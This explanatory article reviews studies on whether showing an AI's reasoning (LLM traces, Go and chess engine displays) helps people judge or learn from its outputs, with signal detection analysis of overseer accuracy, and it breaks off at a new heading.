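# Does seeing an AI's reasoning help people judge its decisions? Evidence from Go, chess and human oversight experiments

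## What does it mean to show an overseer an AI's reasoning?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person, the overseer, checks an AI system's outputs for errors and accepts, rejects or corrects each one. An output may be a move in a board game, a diagnosis, a piece of code or the answer to a question. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act call for human oversight where the stakes are high. The output alone often gives the overseer little information for judging it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers cannot reliably catch the errors of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, from their outputs alone. Many systems also display some form of reasoning, and experimenters can test whether seeing it helps overseers judge the output.

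Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. One question, with four options, was to find the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The model's answer was option A, π²/4 − 2.

Suppose a reviewer gets only that. If she can't do the integral, she can guess, or go by what she thinks of AI in general. Now give her the same answer with the model's working. The model swaps x for −x and adds the two versions of the integral, which makes the awkward eˣ cancel. What remains is the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2, and a standard technique, integration by parts, turns that into π²/4 − 2. She still may not be able to solve the problem, but she has steps to test. Is x² cos x really the same at x and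 −x? Are the signs right? (It is, they are, and so is the answer.)

Someone with more practice could skip all of this. The curve never rises above 0.55 and the interval is a little over 3 wide, so the area must be below 2, and the other three options are all above 4. This check takes a few seconds, and the model's working adds nothing to it. Palod and colleagues wanted to exclude people who could verify an answer directly, since they may ignore the explanation. They recruited participants who knew enough school science to follow an explanation but, they hoped, too little to solve the problem.

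### Forms of reasoning

Chess and Go programs offer a search display, which shows the moves the program considered and, for each, the continuation it expects and the estimated chance of winning. A player who doubts the program's choice can enter her own move and see how the estimate changes. The estimates come from the search that picks the move, so they reflect fairly closely how the program chose it. But the display doesn't explain in words why a position is good, so the player has to work that out from the continuations.

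Language models produce text instead. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes models that use "internal reasoning tokens" (a token is a small piece of text) before they respond. These tokens form the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. The trace can show an overseer which assumption an answer relies on, where the model made a mistake, or where it returned to an earlier step. DeepSeek R1's trace for the integral returns to earlier steps several times. For example, it contains the symmetry rule, then a doubt about whether the rule always holds, and then a proof of the rule. Faithfulness, meaning whether a trace reflects what actually caused the answer, is a separate question.

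Users of the big commercial models mostly don't see the reasoning trace. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of it. *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude 4 models, confirms that developers who call the models from their own programs receive a summary, though they pay for the full reasoning. Anthropic says it does this to prevent misuse. A later Anthropic help page describes sending reasoning steps to these developers in encrypted form.

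Shortening a trace can remove reasoning and add errors, as the integral example shows. Palod and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, condense each trace to under 250 words. Its summary of the integral trace keeps the symmetry rule but drops the proof. It also adds the line "The integrand is symmetric", which is false and has no counterpart in the trace. The limits are symmetric, and so is x² cos x, but the whole expression is not. A careful reviewer could reject a right answer because of the summarising model's mistake.

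A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer is fixed. To produce one, Palod and colleagues gave a third model, DeepSeek V3, the question and R1's answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct. They gave the same instruction when the answer was wrong. The existence of a fluent argument is therefore no evidence that the answer is correct, though its quality might be, if arguments for wrong answers are visibly worse. They also tried a two-sided explanation, with reasons for and against the answer. For the integral, the case against lists possible errors, none of which had happened, such as a wrong sign that would have led to option B.

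Researchers can also look beyond the text at a model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it runs. For example, a probe is a small classifier that learns to estimate from those numbers whether the model treats a statement as true. In principle, a probe could show an overseer something the text leaves out, such as a hint the model used but never mentioned. However, the overseer then depends on the probe, which makes errors of its own.

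### Learning and oversight

Seeing an AI's reasoning can make a person better at the task itself, so that they later play or solve problems better with the AI switched off. This is learning. It can also make them better at oversight, which means judging whether to accept the AI's output when it is in front of them. Professional Go players appear to have improved little from watching a superhuman program's moves and more once they could see its search display. This is evidence about learning, not oversight, because it is based on the quality of the players' own moves, and nobody asked them to say when the program was wrong.

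Learning from an AI and catching its errors don't always go together. A program that beats every human gives a student hardly any bad moves to reject, so she could study it for years, become much stronger, and get almost no practice at catching its errors. An editor who looks up every reference in an AI's draft will catch the invented ones but may learn nothing about the subject. Research on learning with AI is also mixed. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites early studies from education in which students used AI as a crutch and learned less. It also cites work with better results, including a study in which people first tried to find a solution by themselves.

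Experimenters often ask about a third thing, whether people feel helped. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice, 20 of which collected ratings such as trust, confidence or usefulness. They warn that these ratings may not show whether people relied on the AI when they should have. For example, a person can trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

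### Measuring judgement

Each AI answer is right or wrong, and the overseer accepts or rejects it. H is the share of right answers that the overseer accepts. F is the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts, so it measures overreliance. Accuracy is the share of all the overseer's decisions that were correct, meaning they accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one.

Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of people's decisions, 13 measured overreliance, and eight measured the opposite, the rejection of right answers. But a person can score 90% on accuracy without using any judgement, by accepting every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time.

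*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analyzing oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The method separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Discrimination is how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones, and acceptance bias is their general tendency to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

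To see how, imagine that every answer strikes the reviewer as more or less convincing. The right answers form a bell curve of convincingness, the wrong ones form another, and she accepts whatever lies above some bar. The function z turns the share she accepts into the distance between the bar and the middle of the curve, in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If she accepts half of the right answers, the bar sits in the middle of their curve and z is 0. If she accepts 84%, the bar sits one standard deviation below the middle and z is 1. At 16%, z is −1. Discrimination is then

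d' = z(H) − z(F),

the distance between the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it in the same way for people who work with automated classifiers: at zero, a person cannot tell the two kinds apart. Acceptance bias is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

the position of the bar relative to the point halfway between the curves. A negative c means that she tends to accept, a positive c that she tends to reject. All this assumes that the two curves are equally wide, which is a simplification.

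If an explanation widens the gap between how convincing right and wrong answers look, the curves move apart and d' rises. If it makes all answers look more convincing by the same amount, both curves shift up relative to the bar, so H and F rise, c falls, and d' stays the same. Lowering the bar would change these measures in the same way, so signal detection can show that people accepted more answers, but not whether they found the answers more convincing or became less strict.

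A person who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d' of 2. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only the answers accepted about 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones, which gives a d' of about 0.16, barely better than guessing.

Having each person judge only a few answers can cause a problem, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, so anyone who accepted all four right ones would have no usable z(H). *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on telling AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Four out of four then becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

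Berger and colleagues calculated H and F only from cases in which a person's first judgement disagreed with the AI's, and assumed that people who already agreed with the AI would keep their answer. Across ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a d' of roughly 0.4 and a clearly positive c, which means that people leaned towards rejecting the advice. They would look far more accepting if the calculation included cases where they had agreed with the AI from the start. F measures something different in Palod and colleagues' experiment, so the two studies' values can't be compared directly. Berger and colleagues also ran the analysis on 16 experimental conditions in which the AI explained its advice, and found no clear pattern in either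 d' or acceptance.

### When most answers are right

A hypothetical example shows why it is useful to separate discrimination from acceptance. A reviewer judges 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, without explanations, then judges a comparable set with explanations.

| | Answers only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
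| Discrimination (d') | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Acceptance bias (c) | −0.55 | −0.99 |
| Accuracy if 50% of answers are right | 60% | 57% |
| Accuracy if 95% of answers are right | 78% | about 87% |

The explanations barely changed d', which was about 0.58 before. The reviewer tells right from wrong about as well as before, but accepts more of the AI's decisions, both right and wrong. Correct decisions in the 50–50 test fell from 60 to 57, so by that measure the explanations did harm, but an experimenter who looked only at H would have reported an improvement.

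If the AI is right 95% of the time and H and F are the same as before, 950 of 1,000 answers are right and 50 are wrong. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 760 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the wrong ones, making 780 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 855 and rejects 12, making 867. The same shift that lowered her accuracy from 60% to 57% now raises it from 78% to about 87%, even though the share of errors she misses rises from 60% to 76%. She could reach 95% accuracy by accepting every answer without reading it.

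With these numbers, the extra acceptance raises accuracy if more than about 62% of the answers are right and lowers it if fewer are, even though the reviewer's ability stays the same. So whether explanations "improve accuracy" can depend on the mix of right and wrong answers that the experimenter picked. Accuracy also doesn't settle whether the extra acceptance is worthwhile. Per 1,000 answers, the reviewer makes 95 fewer needless rejections but misses eight more errors, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does less than about twelve times the damage of a needless rejection. This is probably true when the answers are restaurant tips, but probably not when they are drug doses.

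Experimenters have good reason to make half of the answers wrong. Palod and colleagues point out that with a near-perfect AI, people who trust every answer are right most of the time, so every kind of explanation seems to work. Also, F is calculated only from wrong answers, and a realistic test contains few of them. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide whether two photos showed the same face, and kept the AI at about 93% accuracy to mimic real conditions. Participants often failed to overrule its wrong predictions. But in the first experiment, each block of 48 face pairs contained only three or four wrong predictions, so changing one decision would change a participant's F for that block by at least 25 percentage points.

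H and F from an experiment in which half the AI's decisions are wrong can be reweighted for any other mix of right and wrong decisions, as in the example, but accuracy alone can't. The reweighting assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare, and there is reason to doubt that. Psychologists who study airport screening and medical imaging, where targets are rare, call this problem the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets became rare, people became much more willing to report that nothing was there, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while d' did not reliably change. In some experiments this raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30% or 40%.

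For an overseer, the rare target is the AI's error, and saying "nothing there" means accepting the AI's answer. If the effect carries over, the reviewer in the example would miss even more than 76% of the errors once 95% of answers were right. However, nobody in those studies was checking an AI's reasoning, and Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with dramatic results inflate the average. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been correct, and overseers often don't get that feedback. In some sorting tasks without it, people shifted the other way and began putting items in the rare category that didn't belong there.

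There is less evidence from AI itself, but it points towards more acceptance. Kokje and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants accepted more wrong AI predictions after a round of only correct ones, with feedback. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the pattern only suggestive. If attention does fade that quickly, an F measured in an experiment where every second answer is wrong will be too low for an AI that is wrong once in twenty answers.

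## Did Go players learn from the AI's moves or from its reasoning?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The rules are simple, but no computer can work through all the possible games, and professionals long assumed that programs would never beat them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

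Other professionals wanted to learn from AlphaGo, but they could see only its moves. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), they had the games against Lee, 64 online games that AlphaGo won against top players, and 50 games AlphaGo played against itself, which DeepMind published in May 2017. These records didn't include the other moves AlphaGo considered, the chance of winning it calculated, or how it would have answered a different reply. Players had heated debates about the purpose of its stranger moves.

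Leela Zero, an open-source program that used AlphaGo's methods, came out on 25 October 2017. Anyone with a good enough computer could run it. Developers then wrote tools such as Lizzie, which displays the candidate moves, continuations and win estimates from the program's search. Lizzie also graphs the win estimate through the whole game, so a blunder appears as a sudden drop.

Shin and colleagues used the 19 months between the two releases as a natural experiment. If professionals had improved in that period, AlphaGo's moves would have been enough to learn from. They improved only after Leela Zero, so they may have needed what the researchers call the AI's reasoning process, meaning the search display.

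### The Human-AI Gap

Counting wins can't show whether professionals as a group got better, because whenever one wins another loses. Shin and colleagues instead compared each move with the one a superhuman program would have played in the same position. They call the difference the Human-AI Gap:

Δ = V(position after the AI's move) − V(position after the human's move)

V is Leela Zero's estimate of the chance that the player making the move will win. Suppose Black's estimated chance would be 52% after Leela Zero's preferred move, but Black plays somewhere else and the estimate is 48.5%. The gap for that move is 3.5 percentage points. If Black had chosen the program's move, the gap would have been zero.

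A gap of 3.5 points is about average. The researchers calculated the gap for 1,357,523 moves by Korean professionals in official matches from January 2014 to March 2020, and the mean was 3.49. The median was only 1.68, so most moves lose few points and a minority of bad ones raise the mean. Both players lose points this way, and their losses largely cancel out.

The measure passes two sanity checks. Winners had a smaller average gap than losers, 3.43 against 3.88. The second check comes from a 13-year-old professional who later admitted using a program to cheat in an online match in September 2020. Her average gap over her first 50 moves was 1.02 in that match and 2.35 in her other 51 matches. One weakness is that Leela Zero was used to score the moves and was also one of the programs players learned from. Players who picked up its habits would get a smaller gap even where those habits were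 no better than their own.

Shin and colleagues plotted the average gap over the course of a game. The curve for the period after AlphaGo was just below the curve for the period before it. The curve for the period after Leela Zero was clearly lower, but only for each player's first 50 moves, or roughly the first 100 stones on the board. From move 51 to move 140, it matched the curve from before AlphaGo.

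Shin, Kim and Kim published a revised version, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, a year later, in 2021. It reports the same number of moves and a mean gap of 3.52 instead of 3.49, and its conclusion is the same. A month-by-month graph replaces a table of estimates, which is now in an online appendix.

### Players in military service

Professionals might have improved after October 2017 for reasons unrelated to AI. To account for this, Shin and colleagues used the fact that South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. Players who are serving live on a base, get short leave every other month and play in at most one tournament a month. They have little time to study and no powerful computer to run a Go program on.

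The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences to compare players who were doing military service when AI became available, and so went without it for at least six months, with players who weren't. Suppose the gap fell from 3.0 to 2.6 for players with access to AI and from 3.0 to 2.9 for conscripts. Since conscripts improved by 0.1 without AI, the estimated effect of access would be the other 0.3, written as −0.3 because a smaller gap is better. The regression also adjusts for each player's usual level and for anything that affected everyone in a given month.

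| Comparison | Estimated effect on the gap (points per move) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only, March 2016 to October 2017 | −0.076 | 0.133 | −0.34 to 0.18 |
| After open-source tools, October 2017 to March 2020 | −0.278 | 0.094 | −0.46 to −0.09 |
| Both periods together | −0.157 | 0.099 | −0.35 to 0.04 |
| Placebo test, before AlphaGo | 0.081 | 0.090 | −0.10 to 0.26 |

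After the open-source tools came out, players with access to them improved by 0.278 points per move more than conscripts did. Chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large. In the earlier period, when players could see only the AI's moves, the estimated difference was 0.076 points per move, which chance could easily have produced.

Conscripts hardly play, so they may do worse simply from lack of practice. Shin and colleagues' placebo test addresses this by comparing players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, with players who didn't. If the test uses the same coding as the main analysis, players outside the military did slightly worse, by 0.081 points, and the interval rules out an advantage as large as 0.278. This is decent evidence that lack of practice doesn't explain the whole result, but the test covers little more than a year of service, and the effect of not playing may grow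 after that.

The definition of the conscript group also leaves unclear whether the comparison includes players' months after discharge. The period after Leela Zero lasted 29 months, longer than anyone's military service, so every player serving in October 2017 was a civilian again by the end and could have bought a computer. If those civilian months were included, the true effect of access is probably larger than 0.278.

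### Do the two estimates differ?

The claim that reasoning helped and moves didn't relies on one estimate being statistically significant and the other not, but inferring a difference from that is a common statistical mistake. The interval for the moves-only period runs from −0.34 to 0.18, which includes −0.278, the estimated effect of the tools. If AlphaGo's moves had helped as much as the tools did, a test with this much noise would still have failed to detect the effect nearly half the time.

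What matters is the difference between the two estimates, which is −0.202. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.133² + 0.094²) ≈ 0.163.

The difference is then about 1.24 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.21). If moves and tools had helped equally, chance would produce a difference at least this big about one time in five.

The errors in the two estimates aren't independent, though. The moves-only regression uses 3,026 monthly player averages, the regression for the later period uses 3,435, and the one for both periods together uses 4,887. The first two numbers add up to 1,574 more than the third, so both regressions must contain the same 1,574 averages from before AlphaGo. If conscripts happened to play unusually well in those months, both estimates would be off in the same direction, and the error would cancel when one is subtracted from the other.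 The calculation above therefore overstates the uncertainty in the difference.

How pessimistic this is depends on the correlation between the two estimates, which the paper doesn't report. If the shared baseline is the only source of correlation, and noise shrinks with sample size in the usual way, the correlation is about 0.4 and the p-value about 0.12. The correlation would have to be above roughly 0.64 for the p-value to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold. That is possible, because many of the same players appear in both periods, but there is no particular reason to assume it. The comparison with conscripts somewhat favours the tools, but it doesn't show that they helped players more than the moves did.

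The comparison with conscripts is also a poor test of whether moves help. Running Leela Zero takes a powerful computer, but anyone, including a conscript on leave, can replay AlphaGo's games on a wooden board. If players inside and outside the military had learned equally from those games, the estimated effect would be zero. The conscripts' own gap stayed flat, so there is no sign that they learned much from the games, but they also had the least time to study.

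The choice of the first 50 moves is a smaller problem. Shin and colleagues picked this range after seeing that the gap had fallen there, and most of that fall came after Leela Zero. Testing a pattern on the same data that suggested it makes the result look stronger than it is. With 1.3 million moves, the fall itself is unlikely to be due to chance, and other researchers also found an improvement in openings.

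None of this casts much doubt on the timing. Korean professionals improved more after October 2017 than in the 19 months before, though it is still unclear why. In the 2021 version, the monthly estimates for players with access to AI are mostly not significant before Leela Zero and mostly significant afterwards, while those for conscripts are significant in only one month, April 2018.

### What else came with the tools

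Leela Zero showed players its reasoning, but it also gave them many more moves to study than AlphaGo had. Shin and colleagues list about 120 AlphaGo games, and more than 40% of those appeared only in May 2017, five months before the moves-only period ended. With Leela Zero, players can get a superhuman move for any position, as often as they like. A player who hid the win estimates and continuations and looked only at Leela Zero's preferred moves would still have had much more to learn from than AlphaGo offered.

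Some of what players learned from AlphaGo's games may also have taken years to appear in their play. By the middle of the later period, they had been studying those games for almost three years. The comparison with conscripts can't rule this out, because players outside the military also had more time to study those games. But slow learning from AlphaGo should have caused a gradual improvement that started before October 2017, and the graph of Korean players' gap is fairly flat until then. Comparing the first 19 months after each release would be a fairer test.

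Players could also use the AI to get feedback on their own games. A professional who lost a game in 2016 could go through it with colleagues, who might misjudge where she had gone wrong. In 2018 she could load it into Lizzie and look for the drop in the graph of the win estimate. Karlsson, a blogger who wrote an essay about Go after AlphaGo, suspects that most people use the tool this way. Karlsson writes that players on online forums who use Lizzie don't seem to look at the reasoning much, and instead look for the moves where the win estimate suddenly falls, so that they can work on their biggest mistakes.

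Karlsson also suggests that the explanation by Shin and colleagues might be backwards. Human players rely on rules of thumb they can put into words, and these rules may have been holding them back. On this view, open-source programs helped because players could see a huge number of examples of good play and learn the patterns without any reasoning. Karlsson compares this to young chess grandmasters who got strong by playing ten or more hours of online speed chess a day. But the essay offers no data for this, only impressions of forums full of amateurs.

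A strong amateur who replied to Karlsson made that point and described another way to use the tool. Suppose the program recommends a move that looks bad because the opponent seems to have a good answer, but the opponent doesn't play that answer in the program's continuation. The player can enter it herself and see that it fails because of one particular stone nearby. She then knows when the recommended move works and when it doesn't. She can't learn this from a game record, because the opponent never tried the answer. The amateur added that this needn't conflict with Karlsson's idea, since working through such variations also trains pattern recognition.

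This is probably the best argument that the reasoning matters. The useful part of the reasoning, in this case, is being able to ask what happens after a different move. A fixed printout of the program's analysis would give players much less ability to do this.

Comments by Shin Jin-seo, who was ranked first in the world in 2020, fit both accounts. In interviews quoted in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), he says he looks at the program's suggested moves and uses it to predict what opponents will play early in the game. He calls understanding the win probability of each move "the new way I learn". A drop from 60% to 40% after a move is an error, and a drop from 80% to 20% is a critical mistake. He talks mostly about win estimates and feedback, and says little about following the program's continuations.

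Choi and colleagues tried to rule out practice as an explanation. If players improved simply because they could practise against a computer at any hour, they should also have improved after earlier programs came out. The researchers found no improvement after Crazy Stone was released in 2015. But Crazy Stone was rated below 2,000 on the scale they use, while the best humans were at about 3,800, so professionals had no reason to practise against it. The test shows that weak programs didn't help, but it doesn't rule out that unlimited practice against a superhuman one did.

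### Memorised openings

The improvement was concentrated early in the game, where memory helps most. Every game starts from an empty board, and players have worked out standard sequences for the corners over the centuries. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked these sequences in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most popular sequence of the AI era was almost unknown before 2017, and its share soon reached 18.7%. The combined share of the four most common sequences rose to 37%, after years at around 8–13%. Players also spent less time on these sequences during games and more on later moves, as one would expect if they had prepared the openings at home.

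If professionals had absorbed the program's reasoning, they should have improved in the middle game too, but Shin and colleagues found no improvement there. They suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex, and too different from one game to the next, for players to learn anything general from them. This may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with their main conclusion, because learning the program's reasoning should give players general lessons that memorising its moves can't. Their conclusion could still hold if the middle game depends more on calculation, so that a better sense of strategy helps less there, but the data don't show whether this is the reason.

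Two of the three researchers, Shin and Kim, returned to the question with new colleagues in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They graded 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They did the grading with KataGo, a different open-source program, so the result doesn't depend on players having imitated Leela Zero's style of play. The quality of play changed little for the first 66 years and then rose sharply.

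They also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their database. After the arrival of superhuman AI, this move came earlier in the game than the long-term trend would suggest. Novel moves also got better. They had been about 0.61 points worse than other moves, and afterwards they were about 0.09 points worse, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

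In the 2023 paper, researchers tested in several ways whether players were just memorising. They removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the rest had improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99% of games are historically new by move 21. So had the replies that players made right after an opponent left KataGo's preferred line.

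Karlsson's essay misreports the first of these results. In the paper, about 40% of all moves matched the program's choice and 60% didn't. Karlsson treats these figures as shares of the improvement, attributing 40% to moves that players could have memorised and 60% to "human moves", but the paper doesn't divide the improvement between the two groups.

The tests make it unlikely that players only reproduced the program's first choices, but they do not rule out other kinds of memorising. A player can memorise the program's second choice, or the first choice of a different program, and neither would count as a match with KataGo. A corner sequence can also be familiar when the board as a whole is new, because the other three corners differ. Players can also prepare for an opponent's deviations by entering them into Lizzie, as Shin Jin-seo seems to do. The paper's "later stages" are still fairly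 early in the game, since move 50 is only each player's 25th move.

Even if the tests had completely ruled out memorising, players could still have developed better judgement from thousands of examples, as Karlsson suggests, without following the program's reasoning in any of them. In their 2023 paper, Shin and colleagues treat the events of 2016 and 2017 as a single change and leave the question of how AI made players better to future research.

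### When players improved, and which ones

Choi and colleagues instead date the change from February 2017, when an update gave Leela, the forerunner of Leela Zero, a deep-learning method similar to AlphaGo's. To measure move quality, they analysed 749,190 moves from 24,973 professional games played between 2015 and 2019, mainly the first 30 moves of each game. Before the update, professionals' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by an average of 0.756 points, and by up to 1.3 points at the end of the period.

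February 2017 falls within the period that Shin and colleagues treat as moves-only. According to Choi and colleagues, programs of this kind suggest three to five moves, give a win estimate for each and show a predicted sequence of the next five to ten moves. If players were using Leela this way, some of them already had a search display for the last eight of the 19 months. That should have inflated the moves-only estimate, which was still close to zero. The overlap therefore doesn't weaken the claim that AlphaGo's moves did little, but it makes October 2017 a less convincing date for when reasoning became available to players.

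Players also couldn't learn much from Leela Zero at first, because it had to learn Go from scratch on computing time donated by volunteers (*Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, 2020). At the end of March 2018, Gomoto was still introducing the display tool to other players in a Go forum thread (*Lizzie*, 2018). For many players, Leela Zero may not have become useful until some time in 2018.

The figures from Choi and colleagues give a rough estimate of when players improved. They fitted a straight line to the quarters after February 2017. The line starts about 0.15 points above the earlier trend in the spring of 2017 and rises by 0.116 points each quarter, reaching about 0.27 just before Leela Zero's release and 1.31 at the end of 2019. By this estimate, about a fifth of the improvement came before Leela Zero. But the fitted line would look much the same if players had hardly improved until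 October and then improved quickly. Even if they improved in the spring and summer of 2017, Leela's display isn't the only possible cause, because DeepMind published 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself in May.

Yearly figures don't separate the two explanations either. ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions, now humans are making a comeback*, citing the 2023 paper, reports that the quality index stayed between about −0.2 and 0.2 before 2016 and above 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. The first full year with Leela Zero, 2018, was also the first full year after AlphaGo's last published games.

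Style of play began to change even earlier. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used professional games from 1980 to 2026 to measure how strongly unsettled areas of the board depend on one another. This "tension" was stable until 2007, rose after 2008, when programs were still far weaker than professionals, and peaked in 2016–2019. More complicated play isn't necessarily better, and the peak covers both the moves-only period and the time after it. The early rise suggests that superhuman programs may not have caused every change since 2016.

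Choi and colleagues found that players under 27 improved by 0.2 to 0.27 points more than older ones. The younger players' win rate against older players also rose, from 53.1% to 58.5%, which suggests the advantage is real. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. Because younger players and players in China and South Korea probably used AI more, these comparisons make it more likely that AI caused the improvement, but they don't show whether its moves or its reasoning helped.

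The younger players' advantage was also mostly in the opening. It averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180, so it must have been only about 0.02 points per move in moves 31 to 180. Better preparation explains this pattern more easily than a general improvement in judgement does.

Younger players also increased how often they matched the program's first choice by 3.1 percentage points more than older players did. For matching any of its top five choices, the difference was only 1.8 points. So at least some of the change came from players switching from another of the program's top five moves to its first choice. They might have done this because they understood the position better or because they had looked up the program's choice.

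Across all ages, players made about a third fewer serious errors in the first 30 moves, counting any move that lowered their chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The biggest mistake in each game shrank by about a fifth. Feedback from a win graph should have these effects, which fits Karlsson's account. Seeing why a move fails should also reduce errors, so players may have learned from the AI's reasoning, but the result can be explained without it.

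The evidence is mixed on whether strong or weak players benefited more. Players in the lowest fifth of the rankings improved by up to 49.3%, and those in the top tenth by up to 44.8%, though weaker players also had more room to improve. But in *The dual edges of AI*, strong players adopted the new openings more readily. By 2021 the ten most common corner sequences made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs "cannot explain why" a sequence is better, so players need a lot of skill to understand it and to know how to continue. That is plausible, but they measured only how often players used the sequences, not how well they understood them.

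Shin and colleagues credit a Go program with revealing its reasoning, but Choi and colleagues say the same program doesn't explain itself. They agree on what it shows on screen, but players have to work out the reasons themselves, and many may not try. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train daily with KataGo by replicating the moves it suggests.

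The timing of players' improvement suggests that having a program to consult helped more than having a set of its games. The evidence on how they improved supports prepared openings and feedback on mistakes at least as much as it supports learning from the AI's reasoning. The win estimates are part of the search display, so the display may well have helped even if few players studied the continuations. To find out whether the reasons add anything, researchers would have to give people the same moves and feedback and vary only the reasons. That is easier to do in an experiment with chess players than with forty years of tournament records.

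## Do chess studies find the same difference between moves and reasons?

Das and Chernova (2020) ran an experiment of this kind in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*. They recruited 68 people online who knew the rules of chess but weren't experts, and kept 60 after dropping those who missed a day or won every game. On three consecutive days, each person played endgames with at most 12 pieces against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Participants always played White and had ten moves to win each game, though with best play White could win every position in at most four.

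Each day had nine games. Participants got help only in the middle three, and the other six tested what they could do without it. Das and Chernova randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

- no help
- move only: Stockfish's best move, highlighted on the board
- engine reasons: the highlighted move plus a sentence built from Stockfish's formula for scoring positions, which counts things like how exposed a king is and how many legal moves a player has
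- fuller reasons: the same, but the sentence could also mention a capture, a check or a coming checkmate, which the researchers added themselves

They measured how many test games people won, counting draws and unfinished games as half a win, and how each move ranked among the legal moves. They also asked participants every day whether they thought they had improved. "Better" in the table means a statistically significant difference.

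| Comparison | Games won | Quality of moves | Days with a higher sense of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller reasons against no help | Better | Better | All three |
| Fuller reasons against move only | Better | No clear difference | All three |
| Fuller reasons against engine reasons | No clear difference | No clear difference | Days 2 and 3 |
| Engine reasons against no help | No clear difference | No clear difference | Days 1 and 2 |
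| Engine reasons against move only | No clear difference | No clear difference | None |
| Move only against no help | No clear difference | No clear difference | None |

Das and Chernova's results partly match the Go result. People who saw the best move along with the fuller reasons did detectably better than people who practised without help, but people who saw only the best move did not. In a direct comparison of the two kinds of help, people who got the fuller reasons won more games but did not play better moves.

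However, the experiment had only about 15 people per group, so a comparison between two groups would reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. That would be a lot to learn in three sessions of 15 to 20 minutes. So the highlighted moves and the engine reasons may each have taught people something without the experiment detecting it.

The content of the reasons probably mattered a great deal. In a position that White can win in four moves, a player mainly needs to know that checkmate is near. Stockfish finds checkmates by calculating ahead, not through its scoring formula, so a reason taken only from the formula leaves them out. A remark about king safety may be accurate and still not help a beginner finish the game. The reasons that helped included facts beyond the engine's scoring, which people who knew chess had picked out because beginners would find them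 useful.

A player could also have learned some of those facts just by watching the next few moves, without a written explanation. Das and Chernova suggest testing whether animations of future moves would make the engine reasons as helpful as the fuller ones. Their system can also warn players who propose a move from the worst third of legal moves. If participants saw those warnings, the groups given reasons also got feedback on their mistakes, which could explain part of their advantage.

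### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

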